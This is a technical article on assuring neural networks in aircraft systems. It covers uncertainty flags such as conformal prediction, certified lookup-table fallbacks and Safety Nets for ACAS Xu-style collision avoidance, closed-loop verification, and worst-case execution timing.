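An *ensemble* estimates uncertainty from disagreement. Developers train $M$ networks for the same task, for example from different random starting weights, and run all of them on each input. If their outputs are $f_1, \ldots, f_M$ with average $\bar f$, the software raises the flag when

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-\bar f)^2}$$

exceeds a limit. Three predictions of 1,590, 1,600 and 1,610 metres give $s = 10$ metres, while 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800 give 200.

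*Dropout* gets several answers from one network by switching off a random part of it on each run. This saves memory, but the same input can raise the flag on one run and not the next, which makes faults hard to reproduce. Developers can avoid this by fixing the random choices before flight.

Both methods miss errors that all the versions share, such as those from a gap in common training data. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) compared how accurately two networks located the same runways and found no clear correlation between their accuracies. This is encouraging, but both networks detected nearly every runway, so the comparison mostly concerns small inaccuracies and doesn't show whether their large errors coincide.

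### What a conformal guarantee promises

*Conformal prediction* turns an estimate into a range with a statistical guarantee. For landing distance, only the upper limit matters:

1. Collect $n$ landings with known distances that played no part in training. These are the calibration data.
2. For each landing, divide the amount by which the prediction was too short by the predicted standard deviation: $r_i = (y_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$.
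3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses. Call it $q$.
4. In flight, compute the upper limit $\mu + q\sigma$, and raise the flag if it exceeds $\mu/0.9$, the distance beyond which the prediction would be more than 10% too short.

With 999 calibration landings and $\alpha = 1\%$, $q$ is the 990th value. If $q$ is 2.5, a prediction of 1,600 metres with $\sigma = 60$ has an upper limit of 1,750 metres, which is below 1,778, so the flag stays off. With $\sigma = 80$, the limit is 1,800 metres and the flag turns on.

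The guarantee is that the true distance $Y$ for a new landing satisfies

$$P(Y \leq \mu + q\sigma) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee holds for any network and any pattern of errors, even if $\sigma$ is poor. It requires only that the new landing and the calibration landings be *exchangeable*, as if someone had shuffled them together. If the airline moves to wetter runways, this condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

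The probability is an average over landings and over possible sets of calibration data. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, this does not rule out an unlucky calibration set that leads to misses on nearly all later inputs. It also does not rule out a group of inputs for which the range is regularly wrong. If the most dangerous landings, those on a wet runway with a tailwind, are 2% of the total and the limit is too low for half of them, those misses make up only 1% of all landings, and the guarantee can still hold.

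Better mathematics cannot remove this problem entirely. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that nobody can guarantee exact coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data. For continuous inputs, a method that tried would have to give infinitely wide ranges, according to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025). Guarantees for large groups are possible. A developer could calibrate wet and dry runways separately, but each group would need its own data from at least 99 landings for a miss rate of 1%, and at least 9,999 for 1 in 10,000. For smaller groups, developers can at least measure how far coverage falls short, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes with free software for this.

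The guarantee applies to all predictions together, including those the flag rejects. If 1% of the upper limits are too low and the flag rejects half of the predictions, all of those misses could be in the accepted half, making the miss rate there 2%. Misses can also cluster, so a 1% rate could mean that the upper limit is too low throughout one approach in 100.

### Conformal prediction for runway detection

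Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to networks that draw a box around the runway in an image. A later stage of the landing system looks for the runway's corners inside the box, so the box must contain the whole runway. They measured how far each side of the box fell short on calibration images and used those distances to decide how far to move each side outward. They allowed 30% of the boxes to miss part of the runway, which they divided into 7.5% for each of the four sides.

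The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, against a target of 70%. Each side moved by 7 to 12 pixels on average, depending on the network and the method of calculating the margin. Enlarging the boxes raised the networks' scores on a precision measure that counts only boxes containing the entire runway, from about 1 to between 53 and 57 out of 100.

This result falls far short of an aviation safety target. Limiting cut-off runways to 1 image in 10,000 would mean letting each side miss in only 1 in 40,000. That takes at least 39,999 calibration images, about 17 times as many as the paper's entire test set. The images should also come from many airports, since images of the same runway closely resemble each other.

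The enlarged boxes can't yet serve as a trust flag either, because the margin is a fixed number of pixels or a fixed proportion of the box. A blurred image gets the same margin as a sharp one if the boxes are the same size. To serve as a flag, the margin would have to grow with the network's uncertainty, as $q\sigma$ does in the landing-distance example.

### Distance and box tests on internal values

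As a network computes its answer, each layer produces a list of numbers, $h$. Developers can record these lists for inputs that the network got right and flag a new input whose list looks different. One way is to measure its distance from the average list $m$:

$$d^2 = (h-m)^{\top} S^{-1} (h-m).$$

The matrix $S$ describes how the numbers normally vary together. The software raises the flag if $d^2$ exceeds a limit.

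A box test stores the smallest and largest value of each number instead. Dario and colleagues group similar recorded lists and build a box for each group. A new list passes if it lies inside any box. They use only lists from correct predictions, so that known errors don't enlarge the boxes. The test is quick but doesn't account for how the numbers vary together. If two numbers always rise together in correct predictions, a list in which one is high and the other low can still lie inside a box, whereas the distance test could reject it.

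Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, try to make such a flag understandable. Their network finds runway corners by dividing the image into 256 squares and computing 384 numbers for each. An algorithm then finds 512 patterns in these numbers, chosen so that at most eight of them, combined, closely approximate the numbers for one square.

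They call a pattern *contentful* if it appears about equally often in images from four different sources, two of them simulators and two satellite services. The contentful patterns they inspected correspond to things like runway edges and threshold markings. Patterns whose frequency depends on the source are *stylistic* and reflect, for example, the colours of one satellite service. The trust score is

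$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j \beta_j a_j)}},$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if pattern $j$ is present in a summary of the image and 0 if not. Training may not make $b$ positive or any $\beta_j$ negative. An image with none of the patterns therefore scores at most 50%, and each pattern can only raise the score. This is the same principle as the status flag's default of "not computed".

The score needed only 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78% of these were contentful. To test it, Valentin and colleagues cropped the images so that some crops showed the whole runway and others left all four of its corners outside the frame. In a pair with one crop of each kind, the crop showing the whole runway would have the higher score about 96% of the time.

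That is easier than catching wrong answers. In normal use, an earlier stage has already found the runway, and the errors that matter are a few pixels in size. The paper gives the network's median error as 1.9 pixels and states that errors above 2 pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. It doesn't test whether the score is lower for images with such errors. The researchers also derived the patterns from the test images they later used to evaluate the score, which may have improved the result.

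The share of a network's output that relies on contentful patterns may not indicate how accurate the network is. That share was 82% for this network and 80% for a less accurate version with a median error of 3.2 pixels, which is not a meaningful difference. The flag's practical advantage is that it shows which expected patterns were missing, and a recorder could store this information for investigators.

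### Sensitivity to small input changes

Many physical quantities change smoothly, so a sudden jump in a network's output for a tiny change in its input is suspicious. In the landing-distance example, the table's distances rise by 24 metres per tonne. If adding half a tonne moves the prediction by 150 metres instead of about 12, the network is probably unreliable near that input. The software can measure this by adding small random changes $\Delta x$ to the input $x$ and averaging the effect:

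$$S(x) = \text{average of } |f(x+\Delta x) - f(x)|.$$

Ben Braiek and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 in a tool for aircraft designers. Their networks replace slow simulations of three performance figures. One is balanced field length, the shortest runway on which an aircraft can either take off or stop safely after an engine failure. They compute the average effect, how much the effect varies, and two similar measures from the network's derivatives. A second learned model uses these four numbers to flag inputs for which the first network's error is likely to be large, and the tool sends those inputs back to the slow simulation.

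Each network had 1,960 test inputs. The approximate counts below follow from the paper's percentages.

| Predicted quantity | Large errors in the test | Share caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum takeoff weight | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| Time to climb | 103 | 93% | 70% |
| Balanced field length | 22 | 73% | 76% |

For balanced field length, the closest of the three to landing distance, the tool missed about 6 of 22 large errors and raised about 5 false alarms among some 1,940 acceptable predictions. At that false-alarm rate, the landing-distance network would have at least one false alarm on nearly 80% of approaches, if false alarms were independent. The limit from the hazard assessment is 1 approach in 1,000. The tool's miss and false-alarm rates are acceptable in a design office, where a false alarm uses some computing time.

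Sensitivity also misses smooth errors. A network that wrongly predicts 1,500 metres for every nearby input has a sensitivity of zero.

### What each flag costs to run

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they add to each prediction. In the table, $k$ is the number of internal values a test uses.

| Method | Added work per prediction | Added storage |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | One exponential per category | None |
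| Predicted variance | One more output | The weights for that output |
| Ensemble of $M$ networks | $M-1$ more full runs | $M-1$ more sets of weights |
| Dropout with $R$ runs | $R-1$ more full runs | Almost none |
| Conformal limit | One multiplication, one addition and a comparison | One number, $q$ |
| Distance test | About $k^2$ multiplications | About $k^2$ numbers |
| Box test with $B$ boxes | Up to $2kB$ comparisons | $2kB$ numbers |
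| Pattern score of Valentin and colleagues (2026) | About 1.6 million multiplications | About 200,000 numbers |
| Sensitivity with $N$ changed inputs | $N$ more full runs, plus any derivatives | The second model, if there is one |

The conformal limit also requires running whichever method supplies $\sigma$. For a network that takes 1 millisecond, ten dropout runs in sequence take 10 milliseconds. Methods that need less computation are easier to fit into a time limit, but the table does not show how many errors each method catches.

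### Whether a network can judge itself

A trust flag depends on the same inputs as the prediction it is meant to check, and usually on the same network weights and training data. It therefore cannot detect a false but plausible aircraft weight, one of the common causes in the hazard assessment. Because such an input resembles the training data, the predicted variance is small, the members of an ensemble agree, the internal values lie inside their boxes and the output changes smoothly.

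Cima and colleagues object more broadly to relying on monitors, because recognising an unsafe situation may take a system as complex as the one being monitored. They argue that developers would then probably do better to put the effort into the main function. This objection applies to the second learned model in Ben Braiek and colleagues' tool.

A trust flag can be combined with other checks. Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system whose monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far from the centreline, if a conventional vision program's output conflicts with the network's, or if a learned detector flags the image as unfamiliar. The designers do not count the learned detector as a trusted component, so the system's safety depends on the two independent checks.

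This is a sound way to use a trust flag if the flag can only add rejections. The requirement could read, "A clear trust flag shall not cancel a rejection by any other check." The flag then cannot make missed detections more frequent, although it will add false alarms.

Developers should test the trust flag on the errors that the other checks accept, and claim credit only for the ones it catches there, because its overall detection rate may overstate how many of those it catches. Suppose a plausibility check accepts 100 of 1,000 wrong distances, and the flag catches 73% of wrong distances overall. If the two were independent, about 27 errors would get past both. But the network may be most confident on the errors that look plausible. If the flag catches only 20 of those 100, then 80 remain.

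## Falling back to a certified lookup table

A lookup table is a convenient fallback because developers can test every entry before flight. Engineers use such tables in two different designs.

In the first design, an alarm switches the system to a table that covers the whole operational design domain. The table is usually coarse so that it fits in memory, and it has to be pessimistic to stay safe between entries. The second design, the Safety Net, has a smaller table that holds only corrections for the network's known errors. In flight, the software checks this table first and uses the network if it finds no entry, so it needs no alarm.

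The first design can handle an unforeseen error, but only if the monitor detects it. A Safety Net corrects every error in its table but no others.

### A table for the whole domain

The invented landing-distance system can reuse the table behind its plausibility check as a fallback. For a 61-tonne aircraft, the fallback shows the 1,620 metres listed for 65 tonnes, although the aircraft needs only about 1,524 metres. Because of the 90% rule for table cells, the fallback never overstates the distance by more than about 11%. If crews could accept that overstatement on every landing, the designer could leave the network out. The network is worth having only if its closer estimates let aircraft use runways that would be too short according to the table.

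The fallback must also avoid the fault that triggered it. Suppose the first weight reading is 62 tonnes and the second is 75, so the monitor rejects the prediction. A fallback that used the first weight would show 1,620 metres. If the second weight is right, the aircraft needs about 1,860 metres, and the displayed distance would be 13% too short. The requirement should therefore read, "The fallback shall use the heavier of the two weights."

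An error in the table is harder to contain because the monitor and the fallback both use the table. If the true distance at 65 tonnes were 1,850 metres, the monitor would accept predictions that are much too short, and the fallback value of 1,620 metres would also be 12% too short.

A coarse table can safely use pessimistic landing distances because overestimating the distance is safer than underestimating it. But if one entry calls for a left turn and the next for a right turn, neither is the cautious choice. Collision avoidance therefore needs a fine table, which takes a lot of memory.

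### Collision-avoidance tables and their size

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another, called the intruder. ACAS Xa gives climb and descent advisories to the pilots of large aircraft, and ACAS Xu gives turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Both look up their advisories in tables that developers compute in advance.

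Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the computation. For each state $s$, meaning one arrangement of the two aircraft, and each advisory $a$, the table holds a score $Q(s,a)$. All scores start at zero, and the computer repeatedly applies

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

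The reward $R$ penalises near-collisions and unnecessary alerts. $T$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Once the scores converge, the best advisory in each state is the one with the highest score.

A turn advisory in ACAS Xu depends on the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million states and takes 944 MB, so together they take about 4.7 GB. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the latest versions of one manufacturer's flight management computer have 512 MB of memory.

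Researchers proposed neural networks to close this gap. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that a set of 45 small networks approximating the tables takes about 3 MB. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 with the tables. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of states where it advises no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it advises a turn, which is when a correct answer matters most. Some of the mismatches may be mild, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one, but the comparison doesn't separate these from turns in the wrong direction.

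The network is used because the full table doesn't fit, so the full table can't be the fallback. A Safety Net avoids this problem because it needs only part of the table.

### Checking the network box by box

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built a Safety Net for ACAS Xu's turn advisories. They used the table's grid to divide the possible states into boxes and tested each box in three steps:

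1. They listed the advisories that the table gives at the corners of the box.
2. A program called DeepPoly calculated limits on the network's outputs for every input in the box. These limits are wider than the true range, so if they allow only advisories from the list, the network has passed. Otherwise, the result is undecided.
3. Two slower and more exact programs, Reluplex and Planet, examined the undecided boxes. Boxes that still failed went into the Safety Net with their table entries.

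In flight, the software first checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the software uses the stored entries; otherwise, it runs the network.

Each DeepPoly pass took about 15 minutes, and the slower programs needed another 48 to 63 hours. To make this manageable, the researchers considered only aircraft at the same altitude and fixed their speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes. The two network designs they selected agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time.

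The proof covers every state inside a box, including those between grid points. However, the test is lenient in the about 13% of boxes where the table gives different answers at different corners. If the table gives a left turn at one corner and a right turn at another, the network passes with either answer anywhere in the box, even with a right turn at the corner where the table gives a left.

Published figures for the memory this design needs are hard to reconcile. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives 122 MB for the networks with 50 nodes per layer and 162 kB for the stored table entries. Boniol and colleagues calculate that one network with six hidden layers of 50 nodes takes about 53 kB, so 122 MB would hold about 2,300 such networks. They also cite a total of about 65 MB for a Safety Net with one table parameter held fixed. Each of these figures needs recalculating before anyone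 bases a memory budget on it.

### Checking every grid point

The German Aerospace Center's August 2026 study, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, replaces the proof with an exhaustive test. It uses HorizontalCAS (HCAS) and VerticalCAS (VCAS), two simplified open-source systems that Julian and Kochenderfer modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. The researchers trained 40 networks for HCAS, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of time to closest approach. VCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory.

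The developers trained each network on every entry in its part of the table and kept none back for testing, because they wanted it to memorise a finite table. Keeping none back would be a mistake if the network had to handle new inputs. They trained each network five times and kept the best version, then tested every grid point and stored the corrections.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
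| Grid points in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points where the network is correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections, calculated from the rows above | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers found that three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes worked best. They also trained the networks to output only the best advisory instead of a score for each one, which reduced the typical number of errors at least tenfold in the smaller VCAS networks.

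The HCAS networks may do badly where an angle jumps from 180 to −180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction but are numerically far apart as inputs. The researchers suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly there.

In the study's comparison of network designs, the median share of stored points was 10 to 100 times lower for VCAS than for HCAS, but the final VCAS stores more than six times the share that HCAS stores. One or two poor VCAS networks could explain this difference by raising the average without affecting the median. A developer should therefore report each network's error rate separately and retrain the worst networks first.

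### Whether the Safety Net saves memory

Julian and Kochenderfer give 40.6 MB for the HorizontalCAS table and 1.22 GB for the VerticalCAS table. The Safety Nets are about eight and five times smaller, respectively. The study instead compares its totals with a 4 GiB table, which makes HCAS about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller, but 4 GiB is the size of the ACAS Xu tables, which cover far more states.

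Those tables also store a score for every advisory, whereas the Safety Net stores only the best advisory. A fairer comparison is with a plain array that stores one advisory per grid point. At one byte per point, the array would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, both less than the published Safety Nets.

The Safety Net loses this comparison because each correction takes so much space. A plain array doesn't store the state, since an entry's position identifies it. A Safety Net must store the state with each correction, and the search structure used in the study takes about 280 bytes per correction for VCAS. If $N$ is the number of grid points, $e$ the share that the network gets wrong, $b$ the bytes per correction and $M$ the memory for the networks, the Safety Net is smaller than the array only if

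$$M + eNb < N.$$

Even if the networks took no memory, $e$ would have to be below $1/b$. With 280 bytes per correction, that limit is 0.36%, but the VCAS networks are wrong on 2.23% of points.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* proposes a compact format that uses 17 bytes per correction for VCAS and 13 for HCAS, and estimates that VCAS would shrink to 20 MiB. However, its own figures add up to only 14.6 MiB, of which the 814,000 corrections at 17 bytes each take 13.2 MiB and the networks take the rest. A search index could account for the difference, but the study doesn't mention one.

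| Storage method | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Original tables with scores | 40.6 MB | 1.22 GB |
| Published Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Safety Net in the compact format, calculated | 3.3 MiB | 14.6 MiB |
| Plain array, one byte per point, calculated | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |
| Plain array, 3 or 4 bits per point, calculated | 0.8 MiB | 17.4 MiB |

With the compact format, the Safety Net is narrowly the smallest option for VCAS. For HCAS, the networks alone take more memory than the plain array.

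A full-scale system would be much larger. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. The researchers estimate that a grid for the full standard would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. If there were still 40 networks, each wrong on 0.35% of states, they would need 168 million corrections. Each correction would also have to store two speeds, making it 21 bytes long. The total would be about 3.5 GB, or about seven times the memory of the flight management computer. Tighter packing would save memory, but the richer table would probably also be harder for the networks to learn. The researchers present their results as a demonstration of the method and warn against using them to estimate the size of a certified system.

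### What "100% correct" covers

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* claims 100% correct outputs across the whole discretised input space. This means only that the output matches the table at every grid point. A real aircraft's state almost never falls exactly on a grid point, so the software rounds it to the nearest one before looking it up.

Moving an intruder to the nearest grid point can change its position substantially. The HCAS grid has no points between 5,000 and 7,000 feet, so the lookup treats an intruder 6,000 feet away as 1,000 feet closer or farther. The grid's bearings are 9 degrees apart, so the intruder's direction can change by up to 4.5 degrees. At 6,000 feet, that shifts it about 470 feet sideways. For comparison, a near-collision means passing within 500 feet.

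Rounding can also change the advisory. The study reports that the original systems interpolate, meaning that they blend the scores of neighbouring grid points. Take these invented scores for an intruder 5,900 feet away:

| Distance | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 feet (grid point) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 7,000 feet (grid point) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5,900 feet (interpolated) | 0.63 | 0.76 |

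The nearest grid point is 5,000 feet, so the Safety Net advises a left turn, whereas interpolation gives a right turn. The Safety Net can't interpolate because it has discarded the scores.

Sources disagree about how the original tables handle states between grid points. Boniol and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu lookup as a move to the nearest grid point, and Julian and Kochenderfer use the nearest point for the VerticalCAS table. If the approved system also uses the nearest point, a Safety Net can match it between grid points too. A developer has to determine which method applies from the standard for the aircraft.

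Discarding the scores also creates a problem when there are several intruders. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that ACAS X uses the scores to choose an advisory in that situation. A Safety Net that stores only the best advisory for each intruder cannot do this. If the best advisory is a left turn for one intruder and a right turn for another, it has no scores to compare.

States outside the grid need a separate check. VCAS covers vertical speeds of up to 6,000 feet per minute, while the standard's design maximum is 10,000. Without a range check, the software would treat an intruder descending at 10,000 feet per minute as descending at 6,000. After 40 seconds, the intruder's projected altitude would be wrong by nearly 2,700 feet.

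As with the landing-distance network, a Safety Net does not detect a sensor reading that is plausible but false. A memory fault that changes a weight is also dangerous, because the network can then be wrong at points where it passed the test before flight, and the table holds no correction for those points. A Safety Net therefore still needs the status flag and the input checks.

The fallback also reproduces any errors in the original table. Boniol and colleagues tested the ACAS Xu tables against ten rules that earlier researchers had written for the networks. For example, if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the system should advise a turn. The tables obey that rule, but four of the ten rules fail in at least one table. The rules themselves may be wrong, since Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the rules should define correct behaviour. Either way, matching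 the table doesn't prove that an advisory is safe.

Four requirements follow for a Safety Net:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| At every grid point, the software on the flight processor shall give the approved table's advisory. | Run every grid point on the flight processor and compare. |
| Between grid points, the software shall give the advisory that the approved lookup method gives. | Compare the two at many states, mostly where neighbouring grid points have different advisories. |
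| The software shall reject a state outside the grid. | Submit states just inside and just outside each limit. |
| The software shall detect a change to any weight or correction before using it. | Alter stored values and request predictions that depend on them. |

The published Safety Net would fail the second requirement if the approved system interpolates. The developer would then need a finer grid or evidence that the differences are harmless.

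### The case for meeting EASA's objectives

Three objectives in EASA's Issue 02 matter most to the argument in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Under Objective LM-04, developers should provide a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than in training. For large networks, the limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful. Under Objectives LM-10 and IMP-11, developers should verify the trained network, and then the version that runs on the aircraft, against their requirements.

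The researchers argue that a Safety Net meets all three because the table is the specification and they have tested every entry. No grid point is new to the network, so the gap that LM-04 concerns is zero. A worse network needs more corrections, but the combined system still passes.

The software rounds each state to a grid point before it uses the network, so the network receives only grid points, even in flight. The uncertainty lies entirely in the rounding, which is ordinary code that developers can specify and test in the usual way.

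The researchers built and timed their Safety Nets on a workstation. A flight processor may round numbers slightly differently, which could change the advisory where two outputs are almost equal. To complete the argument for IMP-11, the developer must therefore repeat the full test on the aircraft's own processor or show that the results are identical bit for bit, as Valot and colleagues require for their helicopter network.

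Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues had already made a similar case for the 2021 design in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), using a draft of the planned industry standard. They warned that parts of their argument might have to change to fit the final version.

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's paper splits LM-04 into two objectives, one for a performance limit before the network is tested and one for a limit afterwards. The researchers see the split as an advantage because the exhaustive test meets the second objective, but they accept that the theoretical limits are still too loose to meet the first. An applicant would have to persuade EASA that the first objective is unnecessary when every possible network input has been tested.

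Meeting the verification objectives would not be enough for approval. Issue 02 excludes networks at design assurance levels A and B, and the researchers warn that a wrong collision advisory could be catastrophic, which would normally require level A.

### An exact alternative without a network

Boniol and colleagues compress the full-size ACAS Xu tables without a neural network or any approximation. They use *binary decision diagrams*, which represent each lookup as a series of yes-or-no questions and store identical parts of the diagram only once.

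For example, take a function that is true when $x$ and $y$ are both true, or when $y$ and $z$ are both true. If the first question is about $y$, a "no" means the function is false. After a "yes", the function is true if either $x$ or $z$ is true. Starting with $x$ would create two branches that each need a question about $y$, so the order of the questions affects the size of the diagram.

The ACAS Xu diagrams encode each state as 30 bits and test one bit at a time. The grid values are numbered so that neighbouring values differ in only one bit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this numbering creates more identical parts to merge. Testing the bits in a better order reduced one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

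Each diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB, and the five together take about 12 MB, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables. Part of this saving comes from dropping the scores, but the diagrams together are also nearly 40 times smaller than a plain array with one byte per state, which would take about 450 MB. They cover about 449 million states in a small fraction of the memory that the published VCAS Safety Net uses for 36 million.

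The researchers converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code against every table entry. The applicant would still have to show that this large program complies with DO-178C, but would need no evidence about training data or learned weights.

Like the 2026 Safety Net, the diagrams store only the best advisory, so they can handle only one intruder. The researchers estimate that adding the lowest score would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. Lookups also use the nearest grid point, so the same rounding problem arises if the approved system interpolates.

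For a single intruder, the diagrams weaken the main reason for using a network, which was to save memory. A developer who proposes a Safety Net for such a table should first try a packed array and a decision diagram. The case for a network is stronger if the system needs the scores, because a network can approximate them. But the Safety Net's corrections would then have to restore the scores as well as the advisory, and nobody has yet published the size of a Safety Net that does this.

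All these methods need a complete table of correct answers before flight. No such table exists for the networks that find runways in camera images or estimate a helicopter's weight, so they cannot use a Safety Net. The landing-distance network could use one if the manufacturer can calculate the distance at every grid point. Its software should then round each input in the direction that gives a longer landing distance, instead of to the nearest grid point.

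### Whether the aircraft stay apart

A network's agreement with the table is only an indirect measure of safety, because an error may do no harm if the next advisory, one second later, corrects it. *Closed-loop verification* tests the outcome directly by following the aircraft's movements and the network's advisories together.

Julian and Kochenderfer used it on the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS networks, without any correction table:

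1. They divided the possible states into small cells and marked every cell in which an encounter could begin.
2. For each marked cell, a verification program found every advisory the network might give anywhere inside it.
3. They calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later and marked those too.
4. They repeated this until a marked cell contained a near-collision or the set of marked cells stopped changing. In the second case, the system is safe under the assumptions.

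The VerticalCAS networks matched their table only 94.9% of the time but still passed. The proof held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. When pilots could take up to three seconds to respond, near-collisions became possible because the network kept reversing its advice. Blocking a second reversal fixed this.

The HorizontalCAS result was more fragile and held only for aircraft that followed the assumed turn rates almost exactly. Retrained networks, which alerted more often, tolerated differences of 0.2 degrees per second. When the intruder's measured position could be wrong by 5% of its distance, the researchers could not prove safety. In many cells, the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn and might keep switching between them. The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so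 a failed proof does not mean a collision will happen.

Clavière and colleagues analysed the early ACAS Xu networks for an intruder that first appears 8,000 feet away and flies straight. After about 12 days of computation, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of starting positions and headings, but only about 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right. They suggest a monitor could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in one of the unproven states. This is close to the first design, except that the monitor would use a map made before flight instead of judging each prediction.

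In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found encounters in which the networks led the aircraft into a collision. They worked backward from collisions to see whether the aircraft could have reached them from a safe distance. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that only flies straight, all of which favoured the networks. A simplified version of the system was safe when they restricted the aircraft's speed more tightly.

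A Safety Net would correct these networks at the grid points, but that might not prevent the collisions, because the aircraft also pass between grid points, where the table itself may allow a collision. Bak and Tran's method could test whether collisions remain. To make the analysis manageable, they round each state before running the network, as a Safety Net already does in normal use. The method only needs to run the controller on a finite set of states, so a developer could adapt it to the Safety Net's grid and apply it to the network and its corrections together. However, it checks the separation only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 1,300 feet per second could pass through the 500-foot danger zone between checks. The developer would need to extend the method to cover the time between checks, which Bak and Tran consider possible.

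## Time limits and alarms for late predictions

A fallback protects the aircraft only if the system uses it in time. Suppose that, in the invented landing-distance example, a new report during the approach changes the runway from dry to wet, raising the required distance from 1,620 metres to 1,900. If the network stalls, the pilots may keep seeing 1,620 metres, which is 15% too short, until the correct distance arrives a few seconds later. In collision avoidance, two aircraft can come 1,300 feet closer together during a one-second wait for an advisory.

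The severity of a delay depends on how the receiving software responds. In the example, a display that keeps showing the old distance gives wrong information, which is Hazardous, whereas a blank display is only a loss of function, which is Minor.

### Average, highest measured and worst-case time

Developers describe a program's speed with three numbers: the average time over a set of test runs, the longest time measured in those runs, and the *worst-case execution time*. The last is the longest the program can ever take on a given processor, whether or not any test run has taken that long. To show that a program will always meet its deadline, developers need an upper limit on its worst-case execution time.

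*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports 10 runs of a network on an Nvidia Jetson Xavier, a chip that combines ordinary processor cores with a graphics processor (GPU). The runs took 24.3 milliseconds on average but ranged from 16.3 to 54.0 milliseconds. A limit of 30 milliseconds is above the average, but at least one of the 10 runs would have missed it. Setting the limit at the slowest run's time wouldn't be safe either, because if all runs behave alike, an eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of being slower than all of the first ten.

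The only published times for the 2026 Safety Nets are averages. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports 20.2 microseconds for HCAS and 46.4 for VCAS on a desktop Intel processor, from 5,000 samples per network. A desktop GPU was slower, at 33.2 and 57.3 microseconds, because the networks are so small that sending data to the GPU took more time than the GPU saved. The collision-avoidance standards require about one advisory per second, and the researchers conclude that speed is no obstacle.

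They are probably right, since a processor 1,000 times slower would still average 46 milliseconds. But the study gives no worst-case figure, and nobody can derive one for a flight computer from desktop averages. Even the slowest of 5,000 runs would be a poor limit, because a system issuing one advisory per second would exceed it about once every 83 minutes.

### What makes a network's time predictable

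A typical frozen network performs the same number of calculations for every input. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs always needs 10,000 multiplications. Each HCAS network needs 20,800 multiplications and each VCAS network needs 41,300, calculated from the published layer sizes. Ordinary programs are harder to time because they may repeat a loop more often for some inputs than for others.

The software around the network may be harder to time than the network itself. The published Safety Nets store their corrections in a k-d tree, a search structure in which some lookups take more steps than others. A sorted list is easier to time because a binary search would need at most 22 comparisons, even if all 4,053,465 grid points of a VCAS network needed a correction.

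A fixed number of calculations also doesn't guarantee a fixed time, because the processor has to fetch the weights from memory. Processors keep recently used data in a *cache*, a small, fast memory, and how many of the weights are still there depends on what the processor did just before the prediction. On a hypothetical 1-gigahertz processor that needs 3 clock cycles to read a weight from the cache and 100 to read it from main memory, fetching 20,800 weights takes 62 microseconds if they are all in the cache and 2.1 milliseconds if none are.

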